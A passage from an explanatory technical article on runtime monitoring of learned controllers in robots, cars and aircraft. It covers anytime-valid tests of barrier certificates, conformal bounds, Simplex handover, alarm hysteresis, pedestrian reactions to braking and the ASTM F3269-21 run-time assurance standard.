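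The 5% failure rate also doesn't apply to moments chosen for a reason. If forecasts are worst when a car enters a junction, most of the failures may occur there, and a driver who looks at the verdict only at junctions would then see a failure rate far above 5%.

### Tests that are valid whenever they stop

Another kind of test lets the monitor check the evidence after every step and stop at any time, with one limit on false alarms for the whole run. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses this kind of test to check an existing safety argument instead of a forecast.

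A barrier certificate is a function B of the state that is never negative and is at least 1 outside the safe set. From any safe state, its expected value at the next step must be no higher than its current value. If B has these properties, the probability of ever leaving the safe set is at most the value of B at the starting state. But engineers often learn B from data, and the requirement on its expected value may fail when conditions change. The monitor therefore tests whether B rises more than chance would explain.

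It keeps an evidence score M, which starts at 1. After each step, it multiplies M by

1 + λ × (new B − old B)

where λ is a weight that the monitor chooses before it sees the new state. Limiting λ to 1/B keeps M from becoming negative. If the certificate is valid, the expected factor is at most 1, so M has no tendency to grow, whatever the choice of weights.

The monitor raises an alarm when M reaches 1/α, where α is the permitted probability of a false alarm. For 5%, the threshold is 20. Let p be the probability that M ever reaches 20 under a valid certificate. If the monitor stops when M reaches 20, the expected value of M is at least 20p. This expected value can't exceed 1, so p is at most 5%, no matter how many times the monitor checks.

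The simplest choice is λ = 1/B, which makes M equal to the current B divided by its starting value. Suppose B falls from 0.10 to 0.02 and then climbs to 0.40. M ends at 4, because the early fall cancels most of the later rise. Setting λ to zero during the fall and to 1/B during the climb would bring M to 20. Cao and colleagues approximate this by setting λ from recent changes in B, so that λ is zero while B has mostly been falling.

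The alarm threshold can also vary over time. A high initial threshold keeps brief disturbances at the start from triggering alarms, while a low one catches faults sooner but permits more false alarms. An experiment compared these settings on a simulated robot arm controlled by a vision-language-action model, with α at 10% and a protective stop after each alarm. The 180 runs included faults such as a rotated movement command or a force pushing the hand. Without the stop, the arm left its permitted workspace in 83 runs.

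| Threshold | At the start | At the end | Limit on false alarms | Runs that left the workspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falling | 546 | 10 | 10% | 65 |
| Constant | 10 | 10 | 10% | 40 |
| Rising | 3.7 | 10 | 27% | 19 |

In one run with the rising threshold, the alarm came at step 154, and without the stop the arm would have left the workspace at step 206. In some other runs the arm left within 35 to 39 steps, before enough evidence had accumulated. The test limits false alarms but doesn't guarantee that an alarm will come in time or at all.

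An alarm doesn't necessarily mean danger either. In another simulation, added noise made the certificate invalid, so it no longer proved that the system was safe. Alarms went off in 47% of runs, but no run left the safe set.

The same construction can monitor a conformal bound over successive flights. Suppose that after each flight, engineers multiply a score by 4.8 if the error exceeded the bound and by 0.8 if it didn't. If the bound fails in 5% of flights, as intended, the expected factor is 0.05 × 4.8 + 0.95 × 0.8 = 1. If the failure rate has risen to 20%, the score typically reaches 20 within 20 to 30 flights. A test that counts failures in a fixed batch of 100 flights can be checked only once, at the end of the batch.

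### Slowing down, replanning or handing over

The system can intervene whenever the verifier fails to confirm safety, or only when the verifier confirms a violation. The guarantee limits how often a violating run continues without intervention under the first rule, and how often the system intervenes needlessly under the second. A car could combine the two rules by slowing down when the verifier gives no verdict and braking hard when it confirms a violation.

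Slowing down often resolves the uncertainty. The car in the earlier braking example needs 2.5 seconds to stop, but only half as long at half the speed. The verifier can then use a shorter forecast, which is usually more accurate, and the next check may pass. An aircraft can't rely on slowing down as much because it has to keep flying.

If the planner replans by trying twenty plans and taking the first that passes, it tends to select plans whose forecasts are too optimistic, and the 5% no longer applies to the chosen plan. Yu and colleagues avoid this by calibrating regions for the other agents only. These regions are valid together and don't depend on the plan, so the planner can compare any number of plans and choose one that meets the requirement for every position in the regions.

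A new forecast can rule out a plan that was acceptable a moment ago. The planner may therefore use a region from the current forecast or any earlier one for each future step. With this choice, if a plan exists at the start, one exists at every later step with a probability of at least 1 − δ. In the heating simulation, where δ was 15%, a plan existed at the start in 999 of 1,000 runs and at every later step in 986 of them. In the robot simulation, planning took an average of 14.8 seconds for a 20-second task, which is far too slow for a car that checks ten times a second.

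If no plan passes, the remaining option is to hand control to a simpler controller, an arrangement called a Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the simpler controller is easier to verify because it only has to keep the system safe or bring it back to safety. A milder variant, shielding, leaves the advanced controller in charge but rejects or changes its unsafe actions.

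The system has to hand over to the simpler controller while that controller can still keep it safe. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), the system switches when the next predicted state would lie outside the region from which the simpler controller can recover. For example, an aircraft that must stay above 750 metres still meets that requirement at 760, but if it is diving steeply, no controller can stop it from dropping below the limit.

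### Whether the warning comes in time

Suppose the verifier's latest measurement is from time t₀ and the violation would occur at time t₁. The verdict is ready at t₀ plus the computing time. To prevent the violation, the manoeuvre has to begin a certain time before t₁, here called the manoeuvre time. The verdict must arrive before that moment, so

t₁ − t₀ > computing time + manoeuvre time

The left-hand side is the warning time, counted from the latest measurement. The warning time can't exceed the length of the forecast, which is why R2U2's deadlines lengthen the horizon. The danger may first become visible just after a check, which can delay detection by up to one interval between checks.

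Suppose an aircraft is sinking at 80 metres a second and can pull up at 40 m/s². It loses another 80 metres before it is level, which is as far as it would sink in one second without pulling up. If the controls take 0.3 seconds to respond, the manoeuvre time is 1.3 seconds. With 0.1 seconds of computing and 0.1 seconds between checks, the forecast has to show the danger at least 1.5 seconds ahead. The two-second forecast is long enough, but the predictors in the earlier invented comparison had median warning times of 1.2 and 0.8 seconds, so at least half of their alarms would come too late for this aircraft.

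For a stationary obstacle, the manoeuvre time is half the stopping time, plus any delay in the brakes, because a car that brakes evenly to a stop covers half the distance it would have covered in the same time at its original speed. The manoeuvre time and the stopping time both depend on the current speed, so a warning that comes early enough in town may come too late on a motorway.

### Alarms that flicker

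When the predicted score is close to the error bound, small changes in the forecast can switch the alarm on and off several times a second. With a bound of 22 metres, successive scores of 24, 21, 23, 21 and 28 switch it four times. A car that responded to each change would alternate between braking and accelerating.

Process plants have long dealt with this by using two thresholds, a technique called hysteresis. *OperAItor* (2026), which simulates a chemical plant with 22 alarms, follows the alarm-management standard ISA-18.2. A high-level alarm comes on when the measurement reaches a limit L and clears only when it falls below L − h. The aircraft's alarm works in reverse because low scores are dangerous. If h is 5 metres, the alarm comes on below 22 metres and clears above 27, so the five scores given earlier switch it on once and off once.

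Withholding some confirmations that the verifier would otherwise have given doesn't weaken the calibrated guarantee. Suppressing short alarms at the start is riskier. A system that checks ten times a second and waits for three alarms in a row loses 0.2 seconds of warning time.

Switching between controllers needs similar protection. Two controllers can each be stable and still make the system unstable if it alternates between them too quickly. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* therefore keeps the simpler controller in charge for a minimum time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead returns control only when the vehicle is well inside the safe region. A system can apply both rules.

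### When a pedestrian reacts to the braking

An intervention can invalidate the bound that triggered it. Suppose engineers calibrate on drives in which the car keeps its speed and pedestrians at the kerb wait for it to pass. The predictor learns this behaviour with small errors. In deployment, the verifier withholds confirmation and the car brakes. Some pedestrians cross because the car is slowing, which almost never happened in the calibration data. If a quarter of the pedestrians do this, the bound may fail in a quarter of these encounters instead of the intended 5%. The system's own action causes this shift, unlike a change in weather or traffic.

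Interventions also spoil the data for later calibration. Once the car has braked, nobody can observe what would have happened if it had driven on. If the engineers discard every drive with an intervention, the remaining drives are mostly easy cases, and a bound based on them is too small.

Many planning methods assume that the robot does not affect how other agents behave. Yu and colleagues make this assumption and argue that cautious driving changes pedestrians' behaviour only slightly. *UMBRELLA* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the same assumption for teams of robots that follow moving targets. One of its examples is filming antelopes, which may well run from a robot and so break the assumption.

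*Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (Huang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes people's reactions to the robot's plan in the calibration. The robot first makes a plan that ignores prediction errors. It then simulates how people would react to this plan, calibrates the predictor on the simulated reactions and plans again with the resulting bounds. It can repeat this cycle several times before it moves.

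In tests with 100 simulated crowds of ten people, the people's positions stayed within the bounds over a five-step forecast 93% of the time, compared with 85% for the older method, whose calibration simulations contained no robot. The robot also reached its goal slightly sooner. It did so without a collision in 98 of the 100 tests, compared with 99 for the older method, so the better coverage did not visibly improve safety.

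The formal guarantee of Huang and colleagues holds only if another cycle would change neither the plan nor the simulated reactions. Even then, it subtracts the failure probability once for every person and future step. With ten people, five steps and 5% each, the subtractions total 250%, so the guarantee provides no assurance at the tested settings. The simulated people in the tests also followed the same motion model as those in the calibration, and real pedestrians may react differently.

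Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates*, use recorded reactions and enlarge the bound whenever the plan changes. They assume a limit β on how far a pedestrian's path can shift for each unit of change in the car's control inputs. If q is the bound measured under the old plan, the bound for the new plan is

new bound = q + β × change in plan

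The new plan depends on the new bound, which must also allow for the change in plan. If the change in plan is at most proportional to the change in the bound, we can find the new bound by solving new bound = measured bound + κ × |new bound − old bound|. For example, suppose the car starts with a cautious bound of 2 metres, the measured bound is 0.8 metres and κ is 0.5. The new bound is 1.2 metres, because 0.8 + 0.5 × (2 − 1.2) = 1.2. The car drives with this bound, collects new data and repeats the calculation.

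In a simulation, a pedestrian moved away from a car, but the predictor ignored this reaction. With 1,000 runs per round and a target of 90% coverage, the corrected bound met the target in every round and settled at about 0.78. A single calibration gave a bound of about 0.54, which had almost no coverage. Recalibrating each round without the correction also failed almost completely at first, and recovered only after the plan had stopped changing much.

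In a second test with quadcopters, all the methods avoided collisions because the other aircraft hardly reacted. The correction is therefore most useful where reactions are strong, which is also where β is hardest to know. The updates happen between rounds of driving, so they don't cover a braking manoeuvre the car has never tried.

A direct test avoids much of this when the verifier has a fixed fallback. The engineers fix the predictor, the bound, the alarm rule and the fallback, then run the complete system with interventions switched on and count the violations, so the data include the pedestrians' reactions. As in the earlier test of passed flights, 59 independent runs without a violation show with 95% confidence that the violation rate is below 5%. Any change to the alarm rule requires a new test, because the car will then brake at different moments.

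### What the aviation standard asks

Aviation has a published standard for this arrangement, ASTM F3269-21, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021). It describes a run-time assurance architecture, in which checks during operation replace some of the evidence that developers would otherwise have to produce at design time. It is meant for complex functions, which could include a learned flight controller, and for commercial products not developed to traditional aerospace standards.

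The ASTM standard contains requirements and best practices for determining the safe boundaries and how much the run-time assurance system covers. It also requires the system's components to meet the design assurance level that a safety assessment sets. The advanced controller can remain unassured only because other components keep its behaviour within the boundaries.

If the decision to hand over control depends on an LSTM's forecast, the LSTM becomes part of the monitor as well as an unassured function under supervision. A calibrated bound with a 5% failure probability is weak evidence for a component that has to prevent a crash. Engineers can instead use the forecast for early, mild interventions and base the final handover on a simpler check, such as a reachable set computed from known limits on the aircraft's motion. A forecast error then reduces comfort or causes delay, but the last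 protection against hitting the ground doesn't depend on the predictor.
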